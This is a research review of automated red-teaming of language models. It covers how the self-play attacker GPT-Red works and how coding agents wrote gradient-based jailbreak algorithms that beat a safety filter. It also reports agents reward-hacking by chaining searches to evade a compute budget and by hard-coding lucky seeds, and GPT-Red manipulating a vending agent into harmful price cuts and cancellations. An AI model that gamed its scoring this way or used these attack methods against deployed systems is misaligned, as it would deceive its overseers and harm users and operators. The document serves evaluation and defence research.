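GPT-Red is the strongest documented alternative to an outside attacker. OpenAI turned GPT-5.5 into this attacker through self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. Each round of training has several steps:

1. The harness picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as reading email or editing code, along with a malicious goal for the attacker.
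2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a web page that the defender will read.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, using a limited number of queries, and submits one final attack.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The harness inserts a valid attack into the task and lets the defender continue.
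6. The training algorithm rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, and rewards the defender for resisting it and finishing the original task.

The last condition matters because a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to ignore everything it reads. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 products.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many OpenAI models because early attackers that faced only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker without updating the defender, it learned to beat that defender but did worse against others. In the test with nine defenders, attacks did not always carry over from one to another, which the researchers took as a sign that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each opponent.

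#### Comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had tried to plant malicious instructions in material that AI agents read. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Some of this advantage came from being able to query the target repeatedly. GPT-5.5, which had no special attack training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target, though not as well as GPT-Red. The models and the humans may also have had different numbers of tries, because OpenAI ran its models on its own copy of the competition, while the human attacks came from the original event.

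Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that people did better than an automated search. But they counted a challenge as beaten if any of hundreds of participants succeeded, which is a much easier standard for people to meet. GPT-Red is also stronger than their search in at least one respect, because it trained on a huge range of attack tasks before the test.

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers handle easily, or at attacks that use images. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person found and asks it for variations.

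#### Results against GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The published failure rates vary with the attacks used in the test:

| Attacks | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, placed in chat messages | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks on the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks and tasks that OpenAI had held out of training | Between 11% and 50% |
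| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |

MIT Technology Review reports the figure of under 23%, along with a rate of over 90% for GPT-5 on the same test. The direct-attack figure is for the version called GPT-5.6 Sol. All the rates point to a large improvement, but quoting only the smallest ones would leave out how much weakness the harder held-out tests still exposed.

GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished training. GPT-Red could still adjust to the new model through queries, but it had never trained against it. The human attacks were older still, and nobody had a chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, a perfect score on replayed attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

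Yin and colleagues trained a small Qwen attacker against two other, already trained versions of GPT-5.6. With ten attempts per test case, it succeeded in most cases against one version and nearly half against the other. These results can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's success rate of under 4%, which is an average per attempt on a different benchmark. But they are a reason not to assume that a model that resists GPT-Red will also resist other attackers. The Qwen attacker might have succeeded because it came from a different model family, because it had trained against the newer models, or because its benchmark was easier. OpenAI could test the second explanation by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

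#### Targets from other developers

All the target models that Wallace and colleagues name are OpenAI's, but one target may have run on another company's model. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built an agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and the researchers do not name the model behind it. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

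GPT-Red's published success rates therefore don't show how well it would attack Claude, Gemini or an open-weight model, or whether it benefits from being related to its targets. Its success could come from its shared ancestry with many of them, its training on OpenAI models, or its strength as an attacker. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run GPT-Red on targets from other developers and compare it with an equally well-trained attacker from a different family. OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, so other organisations would need the company's cooperation to do this.

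Some evidence suggests that outsiders can find the same weaknesses. GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack in which the attacker disguises text as the target's own reasoning. MIT Technology Review reports that researchers unconnected to OpenAI found a very similar attack at around the same time, in a contest to find flaws in an open-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found it first, but the outside team did not have GPT-Red's training or its relationship to the target.

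### Attackers trained for unfamiliar goals

A red team might want to investigate a kind of failure that its attacker wasn't trained to cause. In April 2026, researchers at NVIDIA tested whether a small attacker model could learn to cause such failures (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues). They started with Qwen3-8B and took the attacker's goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks models for security problems, using some for training and keeping others for the final test.

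The researchers first gave a plain description of each goal to a larger Qwen model, which produced specific examples of the goal, general ways of disguising a request, and a checklist for judging success. The attacker used the examples and disguises to write attacks, and a judge model applied the checklist to the target's replies. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed one earned 0, and a badly formatted one lost 0.2. To prepare the attacker for a new goal, the researchers could repeat the process with a description of that goal.

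| Attacker | ASR on practised goals | ASR on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Version with the best validation score | 85.0% | 29.4% |

Training raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points on practised goals but only 8.5 on new ones. Some of that difference may come from the scoring. A judge model with a checklist graded attempts at the practised goals, much as in training, while garak's programs graded attempts at the new ones. For some new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training because the larger model had changed the goal when it expanded the description, so the attacker pursued something that the garak program did not check.

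Another version, which had practised against Qwen3-8B, the same model the attacker started from, reached 37.8% on the new goals. This may suggest that a copy of the attacker is a good training target, but the researchers tried only three. They also tested the attackers on Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. On practised goals, attackers that had trained against other models adapted less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, as might happen if attackers did better against related models. The pattern did not seem to hold for the new goals, so it only weakly supports a family effect.

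### Rules for a fair comparison

A red team that wants to compare an attacker from a different model family with one from the target's own family has to fix the test conditions before it sees any results. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same thing. Each attacker should therefore have the same goals, tools, and limits on queries and tokens, and the target should have the same settings for each.

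The goals should include enough detail to prevent the kind of drift seen in the NVIDIA study. Each attacker should also get the same information about the target and its defences. The red team should decide beforehand whether to count an attacker's refusal to pursue a goal as a failure or let the attacker try again.

The red team should limit the attacker's queries and say whether the limit includes queries made during training. An attacker that makes ten queries during the test may already have made thousands against the same target during training. That can be reasonable if the goal is to find as many failures as possible, but it makes the result a poor measure of the effect of the attacker's family.

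Reporting how quickly each attacker succeeds gives more information than the final success rate alone. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* allows five attempts per test case and calculates the average number used. A case that the attacker breaks on its second attempt counts as two, and one it never breaks counts as five. If two attackers both break 60% of cases, but one always succeeds on its first attempt and the other on its fifth, their averages are 2.6 and 5.

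Token limits are harder to apply across families, which often divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. A limit of 10,000 tokens may let one attacker read and write more text than another. Reasoning models also use many tokens before they propose anything. An attacker may do better on one measure and worse on another, so a red team can report queries, tokens and money spent together.

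Each attacker should have the same tools, such as a terminal for writing programs or a way to restart a conversation with the target. Even identical software can favour one model over another, as when Anthropic's Claude-based harness presented tools to OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar format. The red team should give each attacker a similar amount of preparation on separate practice cases, then stop making changes.

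The target's version, system message, filters and randomness setting should also stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 models the same harmful requests 49 times under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the replies became more random. An attacker with many tries would therefore look better against a more random copy of the same target. The researchers recommend comparing any method that uses many tries with repeating the plain request.

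Some attackers also retain what they learned from earlier test cases, so the order of the cases can affect their results. To account for this, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* runs its learning methods on the same five orderings of the cases and clears their memory before each ordering.

One of OpenAI's tests could be adapted to compare attackers from different model families. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attacked the same coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, using the same harness, with three runs each from a fresh start. The researchers plotted successes against tokens used. The two attackers progressed similarly on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept improving. Because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, the difference probably comes from its additional training. To study the effect of model family instead, researchers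 could replace GPT-Red with a model from another developer that is about as capable as GPT-5.5 and has not had that kind of training.

They would need far more than ten scenarios. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide margins of error. Suppose a relative breaks 30 of 100 test cases and an outsider breaks 40 of a separate 100. The 95% confidence interval for the outsider's lead runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the relative might be as good or slightly better. Running both attackers on the same cases usually narrows the interval, because some of the variation comes from how hard the cases are.

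## A worked case: agents from four developers that write attack algorithms

A person normally designs the algorithm for a gradient search such as GCG. *Claudini*, which a team from Imperial College London, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and elsewhere published in March 2026 and later revised, gave that job to AI agents. The agents wrote and improved the algorithms that produced the attacks. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, but the researchers also tried agents built on models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

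### How the agents worked

*Claudini* took its set-up from autoresearch, a project in which Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent repeatedly edit the code that trains a model and test each change. The *Claudini* agent had the weights of an open model, the code and results of more than 30 published attack methods, and a script that ran any new method and returned its score, the average token-forcing loss (lower is better).

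In each round, the agent read the earlier code and results, wrote a new method or changed an old one, ran it on a GPU cluster and checked the results. It also kept a log of what it had tried and what to try next. Every method stayed in the pool, so the agent could build on its own work. The loop ran without people, although the researchers could step in if an agent got stuck or started reward hacking.

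Every method had the same compute budget, because a longer search usually finds a better suffix. The researchers counted two arithmetic operations per weight per token each time the model processes a text, and four more to compute a gradient. For a model with seven billion weights and a text of 50 tokens, a budget of 10¹⁷ operations allows about 143,000 passes, or about 48,000 passes with gradients. A method that wastes passes on poor candidates therefore completes fewer steps.

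The agents themselves were cheap to run on ordinary subscriptions, which cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, the tool that ran Kimi K2.6. Each run also needed five data-centre processors. GPT-5.5 used about 260 million tokens in one run. It took roughly 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments in a row would take about 32 hours.

### An attack on a safety filter

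The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the open-weight OpenAI filter. The filter labels a message safe or unsafe according to a safety policy that a developer supplies. The attack added a suffix to a harmful request and succeeded if the filter labelled the result safe. An attacker would still have to get the model behind the filter to answer.

Claude developed its methods on a single harmful request, using little compute. The researchers then ran the finished methods on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much compute per attack. They repeated the whole experiment with a second agent that could not see the first one's work.

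| Method | Loss on the training request | Loss on the 40 held-out requests | ASR per held-out request |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, the best earlier method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| Best Claude method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best Claude method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

Claude's methods did worse than I-GCG on the request used for development and much better on the others. The two runs ended with quite different algorithms. One merged two published methods, and the other combined a published method with a way of restarting a stalled search. This difference makes it less likely that the result was a single lucky find.

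The figures are less certain than the table suggests. They represent 19, 30 and 32 of 40 requests, so the two Claude runs differ by only two requests. If a method's true success rate is 70%, chance will typically move its result on 40 requests by about seven percentage points in either direction. The researchers reported the method with the highest held-out ASR in each run of 100 iterations, which favours methods whose results were raised by chance. They chose the best earlier method in the same way, but from fewer candidates. Chance could account for a few requests, but probably not for a lead of 11 or 13.

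The size of the improvement also depends on the version of the paper. The original abstract of *Claudini* gives an ASR of up to 40% for Claude's methods and at most 10% for earlier ones. In the revised paper, the method from the first run that originally scored 40% scores 75%. Earlier methods also scored higher, so the researchers probably changed how they ran the test. Claude's lead in percentage points stayed about the same, but its method went from at least four times as successful as the best earlier method to about 1.6 times as successful.

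### Methods developed on other models

An agent that develops attacks against only one model may exploit that model's quirks. To find methods that work more widely, the researchers gave Claude the harmless task of finding a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. These target tokens have no meaning or pattern for a method to exploit. Claude ran 19 experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, 44 on Llama 2 7B and 37 on Gemma 7B. The researchers switched models whenever progress stalled.

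For comparison, Optuna, a standard program that tries out different settings for an algorithm, ran 100 trials on each of the 25 best earlier methods. Claude beat the best result from all 2,500 trials by its sixth experiment, and by its 82nd version it reached a loss ten times lower. Optuna's later gains were mostly overfitting, since the loss kept falling on the targets used for tuning but not on the validation targets.

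These are the average losses on random targets that Claude had not seen:

| Target model | GCG with its usual settings | I-GCG tuned by Optuna | Claude's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Version 82 beat both rivals on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, although Claude never worked on either model. On Llama 2 7B, it did no better than ordinary GCG, even though Claude had run more experiments on that model than on any other. The average doesn't show this difference, so a red team interested in one particular target would need to test several methods on it.

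The researchers then used the methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the Llama model fine-tuned to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attack added a suffix to an instruction planted in a document and succeeded if the model printed one fixed, harmless word. Version 82 succeeded on all 50 held-out cases, and the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 41 of them (82%). In the first version of the paper, the best earlier method reached 56%, so the lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. Because the test had only 50 cases, Version 82's true success rate could still be as low as about 93%.

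Only the algorithm transferred, not the attacks themselves. Version 82 had full access to Meta-SecAlign's weights and computed a new suffix for each case. The result therefore gives no reason to expect these attacks to work on a target whose weights are closed, whereas Zou and colleagues' transfer tests do.

One of the three development models was Llama 2, and Meta-SecAlign started from Llama 3.3. Meta pretrained the two Llama models separately, so they share no weights, but they count as relatives under the broader definition of a family because they share a developer. The researchers call all three development models unrelated to Meta-SecAlign. Version 82 did poorly on Llama 2, so the relationship probably didn't help much.

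The conditions favored the attacker in other ways too. The method fed tokens directly to the model, and some of the suffixes might not turn back into the same tokens once written out as text, so someone who could only plant text in a document might be unable to reproduce those attacks. The researchers also ran the 70B model with less precise weights to compress it, so it may not have behaved exactly like the original. Making a model print one word is also much easier than making an agent carry out a series of harmful steps.

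### Comparing the agents

All four agents worked on random targets for Qwen2.5 7B. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, did best, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The researchers also ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 without the library of earlier methods, giving them only GCG and access to the internet:

| Agent | Best training loss with the full library | Best training loss with GCG only |
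|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Opus 4.6 was clearly better under both conditions, but the library mattered more than the choice of agent. GPT-5.5 with the library reached half the loss of Opus 4.6 without it. Some of Opus's advantage in the second column came from searching online. Opus found one of the missing methods and downloaded a small Qwen model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of GCG.

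This comparison measures the agents' ability and gives little evidence about whether an attacker should come from outside the target's family. None of the four agents was a Qwen model, so every pairing crossed families, with no attacker from the target's own family for comparison. The first experiment could have tested this more closely, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard both come from OpenAI, but the researchers reported only Claude's runs there.

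A family effect would also be less likely to appear in this kind of attack. When one model tries to persuade another, what it treats as persuasive or forbidden shapes the text it writes. Here the agent wrote a program that used the target's gradients to choose the suffix tokens, so an agent with the same blind spots as its target could still write good search code.

The agent's model family could matter more in *AutoRISE* (2026), which uses a similar loop. Its agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks. A fixed harness runs the program against the targets and passes the replies to three judge models. The agent then receives the judges' reasons and a success rate for each technique. Because the program includes techniques the agent devises, an agent from another developer might produce different ones.

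Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both combined the same two published methods and retuned the same three settings, but chose different values. This may be because both started from the same library, with the same method ranked first. A red team that wants different algorithms from different agents might have more success if it gives each agent a different part of the library.

The comparison is rough even as a ranking of ability, because the agents ran inside different software and the researchers set no limit on how many tokens an agent could use in an experiment. The gap between two agents also depends on the task, and easy targets can hide it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Two models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4, broke 75%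 and 79% of simplified defences written like competition puzzles, but 13% and 30% when they attacked the code of real defences.

### Gains that were not what they seemed

The first run against the safety filter continued to 189 versions, but the later drops in loss were not real progress. Claude's first version had a training loss of 4.56. Merging two published methods reduced the loss to 1.84, and better settings reduced it to 1.19. Around version 97, Claude began trying many random starting points and writing the luckiest one into the code, which halved the loss to 0.60. From version 140, it started each search from the previous search's final suffix, and the loss fell to 0.028.

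Neither of the last two steps improved the algorithm. A lucky starting point for one request doesn't help with the next. Starting from the previous suffix got around the compute budget, because a chain of 50 searches uses 50 times the compute allowed for one, while each search stays within the limit. Claude's instructions prohibited methods from overriding the budget, but such a chain leaves the budget setting unchanged. These two tricks and their variations account for about half of the 189 versions.

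The gains in training loss disappeared on held-out requests, which Claude had not worked on, and this exposed the problem. But ordinary overfitting can cause the same drop. I-GCG also did much worse on new requests, and it broke no rules. To tell cheating from overfitting, someone had to look at what each version did, and the researchers marked the reward-hacking versions in the run's history.

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that a held-out test would have missed. In the random-token task, the suffix was five tokens longer than the output it had to produce, which left enough room for the output itself and an instruction to repeat it. The researchers knew this was possible, but only GPT-5.5 found it. The shortcut broke no rule, and it should work on any target that the attacked model can copy, including held-out ones.

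The researchers excluded the shortcut because they wanted to know which algorithm searches best, and the shortcut avoids searching. People had to review the method to catch this, because the loss really was low and the score could not have revealed the problem. Requiring a suffix shorter than the output would have prevented the shortcut but made the task harder. Whether such a solution should count depends on the purpose of the test. If a red team only wants a model to print certain words, asking it to repeat them is a good attack.

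The third problem was contamination. One agent read another agent's work, so its later methods no longer showed what it could do by itself. The researchers rewound the run, which was easy because the agents had been told to save every new method as a separate version. Researchers can detect this kind of contamination only from the record of what the agent did, because a borrowed method achieves as low a loss on held-out targets as an original one.

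Such a leak can happen because the published instructions direct the agent to a folder of results shared by all runs and to methods that other runs produced. Sharing helps when the goal is the strongest possible attack, but it spoils a comparison between agents. If Kimi K2.6 had seen Claude's code, their agreement on one algorithm would not have been evidence that they chose it independently. Comparing attackers from different developers therefore requires keeping their files apart, as the researchers did for Claude's two runs against the filter.

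### Whether every defence should have to survive such agents

The researchers argue that an attack by such agents should be the minimum test for any new defence. They build on the principle, which Nasr and colleagues applied, that a defence has to be tested against attacks adapted to it. People have usually adapted the attacks themselves, which takes time and skill. An agent reduces that work enough that a developer has little excuse for skipping the test.

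Their results also show how much default settings can understate an existing attack's strength. Tuning alone lowered I-GCG's average loss on random targets from 3.43 to 2.51. A new attack can therefore look like a breakthrough when nobody has tuned the older ones. The researchers ask anyone who proposes a new attack to tune the older methods as carefully as their own.

The agents need gradients, so only the developer of a closed model can run this test on it, and outsiders would have to trust the result. A loss computed on one model also doesn't cover a defence made of several parts, such as a filter, a model and a rule that limits what an agent may do. For such a defence, a loop like the one in *AutoRISE*, which scores the target's replies, may work better.

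The agents also invented little, mostly recombining published methods and adjusting settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect that their set-up partly explains this, because an agent could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a person would test half-formed ideas and look into why an attack failed. If they are right, better software could make the same models stronger attackers. The agents are still useful as a minimum test, since a defence that falls to recombined old attacks is broken, but passing that test doesn't show that a defence would withstand a new kind of attack.

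The dependence on the library is a bigger problem for the proposal. Without the library, the best loss was almost 18 times higher for Opus 4.6 and nearly six times higher for GPT-5.5. Researchers had published dozens of gradient attacks on language models by 2026, so an agent attacking a defence against suffixes would have many methods to draw on. A new kind of defence has no such literature, so an agent attacking it would start with much less. The same minimum test would be weakest for the defences people understand least, unless someone first wrote attacks for the agent to build on.

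## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

When an attacker reports a success, it makes four claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. The target produced the output.
2. The output is harmful or breaks the stated rule.
3. The attacker stayed within the threat model.
4. The attack caused the failure.

Suppose an attacker in the PIN exercise reports that the target revealed the PIN. The attacker may have made up the reply, or the target may have given a four-digit number that isn't the PIN. Even if the target did reveal the PIN, the attacker may have used more queries than the rules allow, or the target may give the PIN to anyone who asks, in which case the attack made no difference.

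If the attacker couldn't tamper with the harness's records, a red team can use them to check what the target produced and whether the attacker followed the rules. To find out whether the attack caused a failure, the team also has to run the same task without the attack. If the target fails in 20 of 100 ordinary runs and 25 of 100 attacked runs, the attack probably explains only about five of the 25 failures.

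Harm is the hardest part to judge because it is a matter of degree. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies from 1 to 5 and counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Other researchers count only replies that would help someone do harm.

The two definitions may differ less for strong targets. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%. A harmful reply from a strong model is therefore more likely to be usable.

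### Kinds of judge

A program is the best judge when the rule is exact, as with a PIN. It does much worse at recognising harm. Early jailbreak papers often counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful.

Researchers usually test other judges against human labels, but human labelling is slow and expensive, and annotators disagree. Three annotators labelled each of the 400 replies in JailbreakQR as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent errors by automatic judges may therefore be errors in the human labels.

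A model judge can be a classifier trained for the task or a general model that follows grading instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared one classifier and three small general models on 596 replies with human labels. These counts follow from the error rates that Gao reports:

| Judge | Replies flagged as harmful | Resulting success rate | Harmful replies missed |
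|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 270 | 45% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% | 254 |

The same replies would therefore give an attack success rate of between 3% and 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier flagged too many replies, and the general models flagged far too few. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and better instructions or larger models might have given more accurate results.

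Mu's results show how much the grading method matters. Mu ran five published methods on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared them with the HarmBench classifier. The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the JailbreakQR replies. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal before rating how specific and convincing the reply is, agreed on 89.5%. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worst on the combined measure of false alarms and missed successes.

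JADES may have had an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same developers created both, which may therefore reflect the same idea of success. But JADES also did best on JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 replies that the developers of a rival method assembled.

### Why rare successes are hard to count

A judge with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and 1% truly succeed. A judge that catches 95% of successes will flag 95 of the 100 real ones. If it also wrongly flags 2% of failures, it will flag 198 of the other 9,900 attempts. Only 95 of the 293 flagged attempts, or about 32%, truly succeeded.

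The problem shrinks quickly as real successes become more common. With the same judge:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of flagged attempts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 84% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 98% |

A judge can look more reliable on a test set where many attacks succeeded than it will be against a robust target, where few attacks succeed. In JailMeter-Eva, people labelled 22% of the replies as successes. Mu's figures for the judge JADES on that set imply that it caught about 92% of successes and wrongly flagged 3.9% of failures, so about 87% of its flags were correct. If the true success rate were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

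False alarms also favour attackers that make many attempts. If each failed attempt has an independent 2% chance of being mistaken for a success, an attacker that fails 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one reported success. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several replies that the judge flags as successes for each request, instead of stopping at the first.

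Gao corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged attacks that really succeeded, and so do Schwinn and colleagues. In the example, 2.93% × 0.324 gives 0.95%, close to the true rate of 1%. But the precision has to be measured on the same test. If the red team used the 98% precision from a set in which half the attacks succeeded, the correction would barely change the result.

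A team that knows both of the judge's error rates can instead calculate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (2.93 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 1%. However, if the real false-alarm rate were 2.5%, the answer would be 0.46%. When successes are rare, having people read the flagged replies is safer. In the example, they would read 293 replies instead of 10,000.

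### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reduce false alarms if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the judge in the example joins two others with the same error rates, and an attempt counts as a success if at least two of the three flag it. The share of confirmed successes that are real rises from 32% to 89% if their errors are independent, but stays at 32% if all three always make the same mistakes.

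Schwinn and colleagues found that judges share many mistakes. They tested four safety judges on 2,746 replies, half of which people had labelled harmful, and the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong. One judge correctly labelled only 17% of the replies that all the other judges had mislabelled.

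These replies were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had kept only those that another automatic judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. This helps explain why the HarmBench classifier did so much worse here than in Mu's tests, where its accuracy on JailbreakQR was 88.3%. A panel that reviews flagged attempts also sees replies selected in this way, so its members' accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to how accurate the panel will be.

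*ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) measured how often a panel of judges disagreed. An attacking model altered 45 ordinary prompts until Llama 3.1 8B made a mistake. Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) compared each answer with a written description of correct behaviour, and GPT-4o mini settled disagreements. The judges were unanimous on every reasoning prompt, but split on 13% of the tool-use prompts and 33% of the instruction-following prompts. Several of the paper's other percentages fit an earlier pilot with 30 prompts. If the split decisions were also counted in the pilot, the rates would be 20% and 50%.

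Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts. That is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the verdicts were "fail", and judges who vote "fail" almost every time will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Llama and GPT-OSS agreed 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.3% expected by chance, so κ was about −0.05. Their agreement rate is therefore no evidence that they recognised the same difficult cases. But each judge cast at most three "pass" votes, too few to show that they recognised different ones. Khandelwal recommends reporting disagreement separately for each kind of task.

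### The study of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8

A larger study shows how the make-up of a panel can change the result. In June 2026, Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports attacks on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker, a version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed, came from a different family from its targets and had only black-box access to them.

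The study used four kinds of attack: the adaptive methods TAP and PAIR, the persuasion method PAP with one attempt per request, and h4rm3l, which applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or presenting it as role-play.

An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Three judges (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) then reviewed them, and an attempt counted if at least two called the reply harmful. Franco later revised the study with five judges, at least four of whom had to agree:

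| Attack | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| PAIR | 8.0% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| PAP | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| h4rm3l | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Confirmed harmful replies | 1,620 | 1,315 | 702 | 620 |

The TAP and PAP rates are per request, since each request received one complete attack of each kind. The h4rm3l rates are lower partly because each disguise counts as a separate attempt. The PAIR rates are hard to compare because neither model was given the full set of requests, and a bug stopped the Fable 5 run after 27 of 55 subcategories.

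The June edition doesn't say how many apparent successes the panel rejected. The revision reports that one of the original judges had accepted 99% to 100% of them. With one vote almost guaranteed, an attempt needed only one more from the other two judges, so the majority rule was much weaker than it appeared. Franco doesn't name the lenient judge, but Qwen3.7 Max is a plausible candidate. It had also been the scorer in the first round of TAP attacks, so in those cases it was voting on attempts it had already selected.

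The five new judges came from different developers: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Franco also added a newer target, Claude Fable 5.1. Across the three targets, the panel rejected 3,623 of 6,840 apparent successes, or 53%. It rejected about 85% of those from PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, but only 6% of those from TAP attacks on Fable 5.1. A single correction factor for the whole study would therefore have been badly wrong for some attacks.

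The number of votes required affected the ranking of the targets too. These are the combined success rates for TAP and PAP:

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

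Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule. Opus 4.8 looked slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 under the two loosest rules and stronger under the others. The last row depends heavily on Gemini, which accepted only 20.0% of the apparent successes, while the other judges accepted 58.3% to 66.5%. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker, Qwen3.8-27B, so some of the difference between it and the older targets may come from the attacker.

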